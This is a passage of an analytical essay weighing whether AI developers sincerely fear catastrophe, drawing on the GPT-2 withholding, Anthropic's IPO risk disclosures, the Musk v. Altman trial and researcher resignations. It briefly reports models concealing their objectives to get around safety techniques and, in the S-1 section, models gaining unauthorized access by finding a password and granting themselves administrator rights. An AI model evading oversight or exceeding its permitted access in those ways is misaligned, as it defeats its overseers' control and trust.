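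But the paper is about accidents in general, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoid superintelligence in it. They write that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision," and they expect AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial. Amodei, who was at Google when the paper came out, had discussed the extreme scenarios with Yudkowsky three years earlier. He may have become less worried since then, or he may have thought that engineers would take a paper with everyday examples such as mopping more seriously. If he was adjusting his message to his audience, he was making the danger sound smaller, which is the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts.

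### The GPT-2 episode

The best-known false alarm in the industry concerned GPT-2, a model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, and six colleagues announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) that they would not release the full model because they feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce abuse or spam on a large scale. They released a version about 8% of the size instead.

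OpenAI "catapulted itself into the public eye" with the announcement, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Some researchers called it a publicity stunt, while others thought it was a sensible precaution. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who built his own copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model did more to slow research into countermeasures than to stop anyone from copying it.

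OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) set out a plan to publish the full model within months unless research partners found a problem or people misused the half-sized one. OpenAI published the full model in November. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers surveyed by a Cornell team rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the half-sized model's, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the original fear "a misplaced worry."

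That judgment is about accuracy and leaves open whether the fear was sincere. Amodei and his colleagues wrote at the time that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. People who wanted only to impress the public would probably have left out both admissions. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also argued for caution on the grounds that the field would need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. By that reasoning, it made sense to withhold GPT-2 even if it was probably harmless.

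The decision could also have been reasonable even if it wasn't necessary. OpenAI could publish the weights later if they proved safe, but it could never recall them once they were out. Waiting nine months cost it little, since it wasn't selling the model. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI strongly believed its warning, because a company that wanted attention could have done the same thing.

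The warning about GPT-2 gives more reason to doubt the developers' judgment than their sincerity. Alexander describes Amodei as constantly insisting at OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release. If so, the warning was part of a habit, which makes it more likely both that Amodei meant what he said and that he tends to overestimate danger. But the fears in 2019 were about spam and fake news, so the episode is weak evidence about whether anyone was right to fear an irreversible mistake.

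### A motive is not proof of a lie

When Coxon resigned, he insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt." Serazio answered that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising." The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff took a similar view of those who signed the 2023 statement. He accused them of bluffing, and told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them." A developer may profit from warning about a danger and also believe in the danger enough to take precautions against it.

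Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer believes in the danger, and 60% of believers would warn the public about it. If warnings were bad for business, perhaps only 10% of nonbelievers would give them, so a warning would raise the chance that the developer is a believer to 86%. If warnings were so profitable that 60% of nonbelievers gave them too, the chance would stay at 50%. It would fall below 50% only if nonbelievers were more likely than believers to give warnings, perhaps because believers were afraid of causing a panic.

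If Anthropic profits from fear of AI, its public warnings are poor evidence of what its leaders believe. To show that they are lying, a critic would need evidence that they privately believe something else.

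## Legal filings and private records

A prospectus or sworn testimony should be better evidence of what developers believe than an interview, because lying in a prospectus or under oath can lead to a lawsuit or prosecution. People who write private emails and diaries don't risk those penalties for lying, but they usually didn't expect the public to read what they wrote.

### What Anthropic told investors

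Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company gives its purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The section on risks begins on page 26.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length the sentence that drew the most attention. In it, Anthropic writes that people "within our organization," other researchers, regulators and others in the industry have raised concerns that very advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," especially if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision. Anthropic then writes that "there is a risk" of such systems taking "harmful actions independently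 and at scale without human intervention." This might happen because a system's aims differ from people's, its objective was badly specified, or it tries to preserve itself.

A false statement in a prospectus can be very expensive, but in the first of these sentences Anthropic asserts only that some people are worried. That would be true even if every director of Anthropic thought the concerns were silly, because Coxon and Hubinger had both voiced them in public the month before. Anthropic asserts more in the second sentence, although "a risk" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

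Anthropic is more specific about losing control of its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. If they misbehaved, they could undermine that work or end up "operating outside of our intended controls." Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage about flaws that pass from one generation of models to the next "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate." That comes close to describing an irreversible error, but the harm Anthropic describes to investors is that it might be less able to release useful models.

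The warning about insurance matters most to the argument about lawsuits. Anthropic writes that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover the harm. Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover all of an ordinary claim, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. Anthropic therefore comes close to admitting that a large enough accident would leave it judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awarded. A company could admit this without expecting such an accident, so the warning supports the argument about liability more than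 it supports any claim about what Anthropic's leaders fear.

### How long the list of risks is

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares it with other technology companies' filings and calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and Meta used 15,600. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that the section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Like Anthropic, SpaceX trains frontier models, and it also launches rockets.

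However, the length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of how worried its developers are. Hardly anyone thinks quantum computers might kill everybody, yet Quantinuum's risk section is more than three times as long as Meta's. Much of Anthropic's covers ordinary business problems, such as its reliance on a few large customers, its dispute with the Pentagon and its commitments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

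OpenAI's prospectus is the natural comparison with Anthropic's. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's prospectus would probably be public by the time Anthropic set its share price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that different law firms were working on the two listings. If both prospectuses described extinction in almost the same words, the wording would probably reflect legal custom more than either company's beliefs. It would be more interesting if OpenAI's left extinction out, because Altman signed the 2023 statement about it, and investors could later ask why he had told the public and not them.

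### Why lawyers warn about everything

The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with unusually few consequences. The company now had to put its view of the risks in a document that its officers and directors would sign, which is a good reason to take the filing more seriously than a podcast. But while the signatures discourage a company from leaving out a risk, they do very little to discourage it from including one.

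Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact it needed to include. The company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the price investors paid. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). These investors could therefore recover at most roughly that amount. An investor is unlikely to win damages over a warning about a disaster that never happened.

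Suppose Anthropic's lawyers saw only a 1 in 10,000 chance that leaving out the sentence about existential risk would someday cost the company $10 billion. Including it would still save an expected $1 million, at no cost. Their concern would be a disaster short of extinction that lowered the share price. Investors could then sue, citing what Anthropic's own researchers had said in September and asking why the prospectus didn't mention it.

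A company that thought extinction was absurd would therefore include the warning too. If 99% of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would include it, and 95% of insincere ones would, then an outsider who starts out 50% confident that the company is sincere should be only 51% confident after seeing the warning.

The law also explains some of the candor about events that have already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over filings that described misuse of its users' data as something that might occur, when a political consultancy had already misused it. Anthropic reported as fact that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Mills describes one model that found a password, gave itself an administrator's access and changed the system's settings. But Anthropic had already announced these incidents,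 so repeating them revealed little, and calling them hypothetical would have been legally risky.

Investors do not seem to have minded any of it, as the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. Reuters had reported the wording about existential risk on 29 September, nearly two months earlier, and the blogger Reece (2026) responded, "Yawn." Some buyers may have thought the warning was routine legal language. Even a buyer who believed it had little reason to prefer another company's shares, since extinction would make those worthless too.

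### Whether the filing plays the danger down

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and came to almost the opposite conclusion from the newspapers. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot" because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

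This differs greatly from what people at the company say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade. Few of the other risks on those 93 pages can have a 10% chance of making the shares worthless, so a prospectus based on either man's estimate would list extinction first and give its probability.

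In their letter to investors, the founders write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good," which is equally true of electricity. Elsewhere Anthropic promises faster science, higher economic growth and cures for major diseases. It put its talk of extinction in the section that investors are most likely to skip. That counts against one version of the marketing explanation, that such talk is mainly meant to impress investors, because this was the moment to use it. Ortutay reasonably argues in defense of the marketing explanation that AI's enormous risk combined with its enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. But Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and that pitch requires only a danger it can manage.

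Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic underplays its willingness to pay for safety. The company does warn investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests show a problem, and that this could hurt its competitive position. The warning protects Anthropic's freedom to be careful, because shareholders who lost money over a delay could hardly claim they weren't warned, but it doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

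The filing and the staff's statements may differ because Anthropic's leaders as a group are less worried than Hubinger, or because they softened the message to sell shares. The difference could also come from the lawyers, who had to consider a second kind of lawsuit.

### The legal cost of candor

A person hurt by a product usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm. The best proof is a document showing that the company did foresee it. In 1981, a California court upheld punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had shown the danger, and its managers had sold the car without making fairly cheap fixes to the design.

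Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Less than three weeks later, the four nonprofits that sued in San Francisco quoted such statements in their complaint.

A lawyer drafting the prospectus therefore has to guard against two kinds of lawsuit, one from a shareholder who says the company disclosed too little and one from an injured person who says it knew about the danger. "Concerns have been raised" is a good defense against both, because it discloses the danger without admitting that the company believes in it. A competent lawyer would have written the wording that Mowshowitz objects to whether or not the directors were frightened. That wording is therefore weak evidence that they are less frightened than they claim, and the long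 list of risks is also weak evidence that they are frightened.

How much a written warning costs an AI developer in court depends on the size of the accident it predicts. Suppose an AI agent does $1 billion of damage to a chain of hospitals. The victims might have a 30% chance of winning if there were no record that the developer expected anything of the kind, and a 60% chance if they found a memo in which an engineer had predicted it. The memo would then raise the developer's expected payment by $300 million. A memo predicting extinction would not raise its expected payment for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. That memo could still hurt the company in the hospital case, where the victims' lawyer would read it to the jury as proof of recklessness. But injury law attaches the most liability to specific warnings about accidents that people would survive, which are also the warnings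 engineers most need to write.

A memo can also help the defense if the company acted on it, since finding and fixing a fault is good evidence of reasonable care. The memo is dangerous to a company that recorded a problem and then carried on without fixing it.

Companies try to limit written records that could be used against them in court. In 2024, a federal judge who ruled against Google in an antitrust case wrote that he was taken aback by the lengths to which it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained its employees not to use certain words and had let many of their chats be deleted automatically after a day. That case was about competition, but a lawyer worried about injury suits could give AI researchers similar advice. If a court someday opened a developer's files and found few messages expressing worry, outsiders could not tell whether the staff had been unworried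 or had avoided putting their worries in writing. Messages that did express worry would be better evidence of belief, because the people who wrote them would have been taking a risk.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote and swore to

A lawsuit has already let outsiders see some of OpenAI's private records. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed its charitable mission. The trial in spring 2026 brought emails, text messages and parts of Brockman's diary into court.

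In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. In June he sent Musk a five-part plan for a laboratory, which is one of the exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). So OpenAI didn't make up the race argument later to explain its products. But Musk was already famous for fearing AI and had money to give, so Altman had good reason to sound worried about it, even in a private email.

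The most common fear in these records is that the wrong person would control artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks as a human can. At first that person was Hassabis, whose company DeepMind belonged to Google. In a 2016 email, Musk called DeepMind the "Super Bowl" and OpenAI the "Puppy Bowl," according to AI Directory, and Brockman recalled a dinner at which Musk asked whether Hassabis was evil. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

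By 2017 Musk's co-founders were worried about him. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned him that a company one person could control might produce the same "AGI dictatorship" they feared from their competitors. Altman told the jury that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control of a proposed for-profit company. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that the founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died, and that Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe he should pass it to his children.

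These arguments are fairly good evidence that the founders expected AI to become enormously powerful, because people who regarded AGI as a sales pitch would have had little reason to quarrel in private over who would control it. The arguments are much weaker evidence that anyone feared an accident, because someone who expects a technology to dominate the world may simply want to own it.

An AGI dictatorship could be irreversible, and its ruler could be powerful enough to ignore the courts. In that sense the founders' fear fits the argument about lawsuits. But they feared that somebody would seize power on purpose. None of the messages described here concerns a developer who means well, makes one mistake and gets no second attempt.

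Musk kept returning to AI doomsday scenarios in his testimony, though SFist (2026) suspected he was trying to help his case. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied through hours of questions that Musk's safety concerns "seemed to sharpen whenever someone else had the wheel," in the words of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). If Savitt was right, Musk's fear looks like a motivated belief. The oath doesn't help much in deciding whether he was. It makes lying about events riskier, such as whether Musk demanded control in 2017, because other people were in the room. But nobody can prosecute a witness for overstating how likely AI is to kill everyone unless they can prove he privately believed something else.

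### Who chose the documents

Lawyers on both sides chose what the jury saw. OpenAI's lawyers used private texts and emails to portray Musk as hungry for power, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk's lawyers used a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman wrote that if OpenAI became a for-profit company within months of presenting itself as a nonprofit, then "we were lying all along." IBTimes UK's *Smoking Gun Memo Rocks OpenAI Trial as Elon Musk Faces 'Painful' Grilling* says Musk's team treated that line as a smoking gun. A diary is better evidence of what someone believes than an email, because the writer has no reader to impress, but this entry is about the company's legal form, not the dangers of AI.

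Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the selection of messages further. SecurityWeek reported that she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." If the founders had exchanged 500 messages about fatal accidents and 50 about who should be in charge, a trial about control would mostly have revealed the 50. The lack of messages about irreversible errors is therefore very weak evidence that the founders did not worry about them.

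Claims that help neither side against the other are more reliable. Musk and Altman both said they had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's control, and each accused the other of seeking that control. Both had reason to make themselves look good, but the 2017 warning shows that their colleagues treated the danger as real at the time.

### Planning for the day after

More recent evidence of private fears comes from an Axios report of 9 October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which describes worst-case planning by top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. They were privately rehearsing for a "public and political revolt" after an AI disaster, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026). They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that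 knocked out something like banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) adds that they were preparing for a possible crackdown by American regulators.

This matches Amodei's September warning about a botnet. If executives are making the same forecast in private and spending time planning for it, they probably didn't invent the danger for the public. The evidence is weaker because someone told Axios about the planning less than a month after the companies had asked for help in slowing down, and a company that wanted to be taken seriously might have welcomed the coverage.

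The executives were planning for an event that most people would survive, so voters could still revolt and Congress could still pass laws. Based on these reports, the disaster that executives privately expect soonest would be catastrophic but not irreversible, and Sacks's lawsuits could address part of it.

The executives may still fear something worse. A company plans for public anger only in scenarios where people survive, so even executives convinced that AI might kill everyone would leave extinction out of this exercise.

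## What researchers gave up by leaving or speaking out

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked there for four months and would have owned his first shares in the company after two more. His warning is stronger evidence of what he believes if he gave up a lot and could expect little in return.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent about three years working on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. In this stage, a model learns from enormous amounts of text before anyone teaches it how to behave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Staff at Anthropic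 had, he said, but they were racing to build superintelligence first because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

He also wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces that post along with replies from people at several AI companies. In another post, which the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, Coxon suggested that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities."

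According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. He didn't call it fake or accuse either company of breaking a particular law or promise. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners. His resignation therefore gave outsiders his opinion of the danger and his account of what his colleagues thought, but no hidden misconduct to investigate.

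### What it cost him

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs outright. Coxon's first shares would have vested in about November. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told Axios, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

The size of his grant isn't public. Suppose it was $4 million over four years, with the first $500,000 due after six months. If he had already decided to quit, he could have collected that $500,000 by keeping quiet for two more months. The other $3.5 million would have paid for work he no longer planned to do, so it counts as a sacrifice only if he can't earn as much elsewhere. He probably can't, because he said he was leaving the industry.

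He still had shares in OpenAI, which made the loss easier to bear. They also gave him a possible motive, since his warning could have made him richer if the marketing explanation is right and talk of extinction makes AI companies more valuable. But he had just called OpenAI irresponsible and suggested a ban on improving its products, which was unlikely to raise its share price.

People also disagree about how long he was at Anthropic. Fortune ran the Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, with a headline describing three years there, though he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. Paddo mentions a report that he joined only in July, and critics who say he stayed for six weeks. If they are right, he was further from his first shares than he told Axios, and waiting for them would have been a little harder.

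The attention Jacob Coxon received made up for some of what he gave up. CNN interviewed him the next evening, and by Sunday he was on national television again, where he told George Stephanopoulos that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response," according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). The speaker of New York's City Council then invited him to testify on 5 October alongside AI companies, as The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that morning.

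He had hoped for some response. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his first post. Later in September the news site Pirate Wires claimed, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking his interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organization. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the claim to a forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. If the claim is true, he misled people about who was helping him. It would be much weaker evidence about whether he was afraid, because someone who was frightened would need publicity at least as much as someone who was vain.

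Coxon couldn't have counted on becoming famous. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, got about 6 million when he announced his resignation in 2024, and another Anthropic researcher got about 1 million in February 2026. Coxon could reasonably have expected a few million views and a week of interviews, and that expectation matters in judging his motives, not the attention he received.

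### Hubinger's reply

Coxon wrote that AI developers earnestly believe in the danger. About an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed this and put the danger at more than 10% within a decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

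Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up much less than Coxon, but he still took a risk. Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public, when lawyers want employees to say as little as possible, and anyone who later sued the company could quote him. He might have lost influence or the goodwill of colleagues who were about to become rich.

Hubinger also stood to gain. Many safety researchers admire candor, and Anthropic recruits from among them. The reply made Anthropic look honest, which helps a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." If Hubinger had guessed that Amodei, his boss, felt that way, he would have expected little trouble.

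Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more convincing than his estimate above 10%, because it could hurt him more. As head of an alignment team, he can easily give a high estimate, since his work matters more if the danger is great. It is harder for him to admit that there is no plan, because he is one of the people Anthropic pays to make one, and Zeteo asked him whether that wasn't his job. His worry is also older than his job at Anthropic. In 2019 he was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about how a trained system could end up pursuing a goal its makers never chose.

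Other employees soon joined him. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers." Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what probability to give "literal extinction" but found the pace "frankly terrifying." Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival.

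Thomas's offer to pay millions for a one-point improvement in the chance of survival is hard to test, because nobody can sell him that improvement. If he could act on the offer, it would mean a good deal. At $10 million a life, a one-point improvement in his own chance of survival is worth $100,000, so someone who would pay millions for it must care a lot about other people too. But he made the offer without giving up any shares.

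These replies aren't independent. Once Hubinger had spoken and nobody had fired him, it was safer for the next person to speak. Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held because others have revealed it first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own judgment and copy what everyone else appears to think, which would create new beliefs. Wang and Hubinger wrote within a day about views they said were already common around them, which sounds more like a preference cascade. The millions of people who pressed "like" may have been part of an information cascade.

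### Earlier departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, is the clearest case of a researcher risking money to stay free to speak. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI's exit papers required him to promise never to criticize the company and allowed it to take back his vested shares if he refused. He refused, even though the shares were worth about $1.7 million, according to the *New York Times*, and made up at least 85% of his family's wealth, by his own account.

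Coxon would have lost his shares by quitting that day for any reason, but Kokotajlo could have quit and kept his by signing an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. The company was in effect penalizing only criticism, so someone who was merely tired of the job would have signed. After Kelsey Piper reported on the exit papers in *Vox* in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat and Kokotajlo kept his shares. That doesn't weaken the evidence much, because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

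Geoffrey Hinton gave up much less money when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had worked there for a decade and could have retired anyway. He said he was leaving so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He has since put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He risked part of his reputation by warning that the work he is famous for could lead to catastrophe. But he was near the end of his career, and the warning brought him a larger audience than he had ever had.

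Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril." He wrote that the peril came from several connected crises, not only from AI, and he planned to study poetry. Giving up a job at a leading AI company for poetry is expensive and probably won't lead to a better-paid job in the industry. A large sacrifice shows that a person cared about something, but outsiders have to read what he wrote to find out what. Sharma's departure is weak evidence that he feared one irreversible mistake, because he didn't describe one.

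Other researchers recovered much of what they gave up. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and within the month he had moved to Anthropic to do similar work. Huamani notes that Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI to start it in 2021, and that it later became worth far more than the jobs they had left, though they couldn't have known that it would. Researchers who leave today know that rival companies, new nonprofits and journalists may all want them, so a public resignation is a smaller sacrifice, and weaker evidence of what they believe, than it was in 2021.

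### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that tests AI models, and he said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

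The three lost their jobs, but they may not have knowingly risked them. If Korbak's account is right, he thought he was doing ordinary work and didn't expect to be punished, so losing his job is weak evidence of how strongly he believed in the danger. If the three knowingly broke a rule because they were afraid, their conduct would be better evidence of belief, but OpenAI would have had a better reason to fire them. Outsiders can't yet tell which is closer to the truth.

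The firings may matter more for their effect on other employees than for what they reveal about these three researchers. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues now think they could lose their jobs for a careless conversation, fewer of them will speak. Those who do will be taking a bigger risk, so outsiders should give their warnings more weight and infer less from the silence of the rest.

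### Why a believer might stay

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith believes much the same as Coxon but made the opposite choice. He studied the dangers of AI for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, then left for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. When he left, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or helping to cause the disaster, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

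His fear is also unusually close to the belief behind the argument about lawsuits. He writes that the best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem for people. Those systems would have to solve it in a field that "does not allow for empirical iteration on safety-critical failures," which means nobody could learn from the worst mistakes by making them.

He joined because he thought it might be the most useful thing he could do. He believed other companies would build the technology anyway, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. An AI company can also do things that outsiders can't, such as share convincing evidence of danger or show its rivals how to test for it. He wasn't certain that Anthropic did more good than harm, but he thought one person's work there could be worthwhile even if it didn't, and gave Hubinger's as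 an example.

The evidence of his fear is in what he wrote about AI before an AI company paid him, and in the essay he published about Anthropic just before he started working there. Taking the job isn't evidence of fear, because it wasn't a sacrifice. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. They evidently found it acceptable, perhaps because they valued honesty and perhaps because frank essays attract more people like him.

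Coxon left and Carlsmith joined while holding similar beliefs, so outsiders can't tell who holds those beliefs by who leaves. They disagree mainly about whether a worried person does more good on the inside. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic should perhaps drop out of the race at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### What keeps people quiet

A worried employee with unvested shares loses money by leaving and may also lose money by speaking out. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford both to quit and to see Anthropic's shares fall. He also worried about what he called the "maybe-echo-chamber-y" environment. Anthropic would have to approve anything he wrote about his work there, though he could write freely about AI in general. He expected social pressure and the extra scrutiny that comes with the job to discourage him from writing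 some things, even where no formal rule applied.

The same pressures can silence someone who thinks the danger is nonsense. At Anthropic, that person would be contradicting the chief executive, the head of alignment science and probably several friends. He would also be questioning the company's stated reason for existing when his shares were about to become valuable. If his best evidence was an internal test in which a new model failed at something simple, confidentiality would stop him from publishing it. He could leave for a start-up without ever mentioning extinction, and no newspaper would report his disbelief as the reason he quit.

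Confidentiality can also make a warning sound stronger than it is. A former employee who hints at what he saw at the company is hard to contradict, because the people who saw the same things can't discuss them. Coxon mostly avoided this by arguing from incidents the companies had already disclosed and from what colleagues had told him.

### How far the evidence reaches

Coxon very probably believes what he wrote. He gave up money he could have had by waiting, left a well-paid industry and accused both companies that had employed him. The main alternative is that he wanted fame, but he had little reason to expect so much of it. The evidence that Kokotajlo is sincere is stronger still. Neither man has shown that he is right about the danger, but their actions would be hard to explain as marketing for their former employers.

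Researchers' sacrifices are weaker evidence of their colleagues' beliefs than of their own. Suppose ten people publicly resign from a company of 5,000. If 1 in 50 worried employees would do that, about 500 employees are worried. If only 1 in 500 would, all 5,000 are. Outsiders can count the resignations, but they don't know which fraction is right. They would learn far more from an anonymous survey of the staff, especially if the company couldn't choose who answered.

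Will DePue, a former colleague, called Coxon a "normal researcher," according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), which suggests that his views weren't unusual among his peers, though AI companies don't hire at random. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, blames Coxon's fears on the places he worked, but Coxon had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, while he was still at school. People who already fear AI may look for jobs where they can do something about it, and then spend years among others who did the same. They do agree with each other, but partly because of beliefs they held before they worked at an AI company.

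Coxon also describes the two companies differently. He had spent well over two years at OpenAI, where he thought people had not taken in the stakes, and four months at Anthropic, where he thought they had. His sweeping claim about "the people building AI" therefore fits Anthropic better, though he had spent much less time there. Wang's and Hubinger's replies support what he says about Anthropic. His account suggests that a few people at OpenAI are very worried, while many rarely think about the stakes.

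Evidence about executives is mostly second-hand. Coxon said he had heard senior people express fear, but he didn't name them. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," as Nolan reports. But before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, whether in leadership or on staff. Marks and Carlsmith could both be right if the leaders worry more than their employees but less than Carlsmith does, or if the leaders became more worried during 2026.

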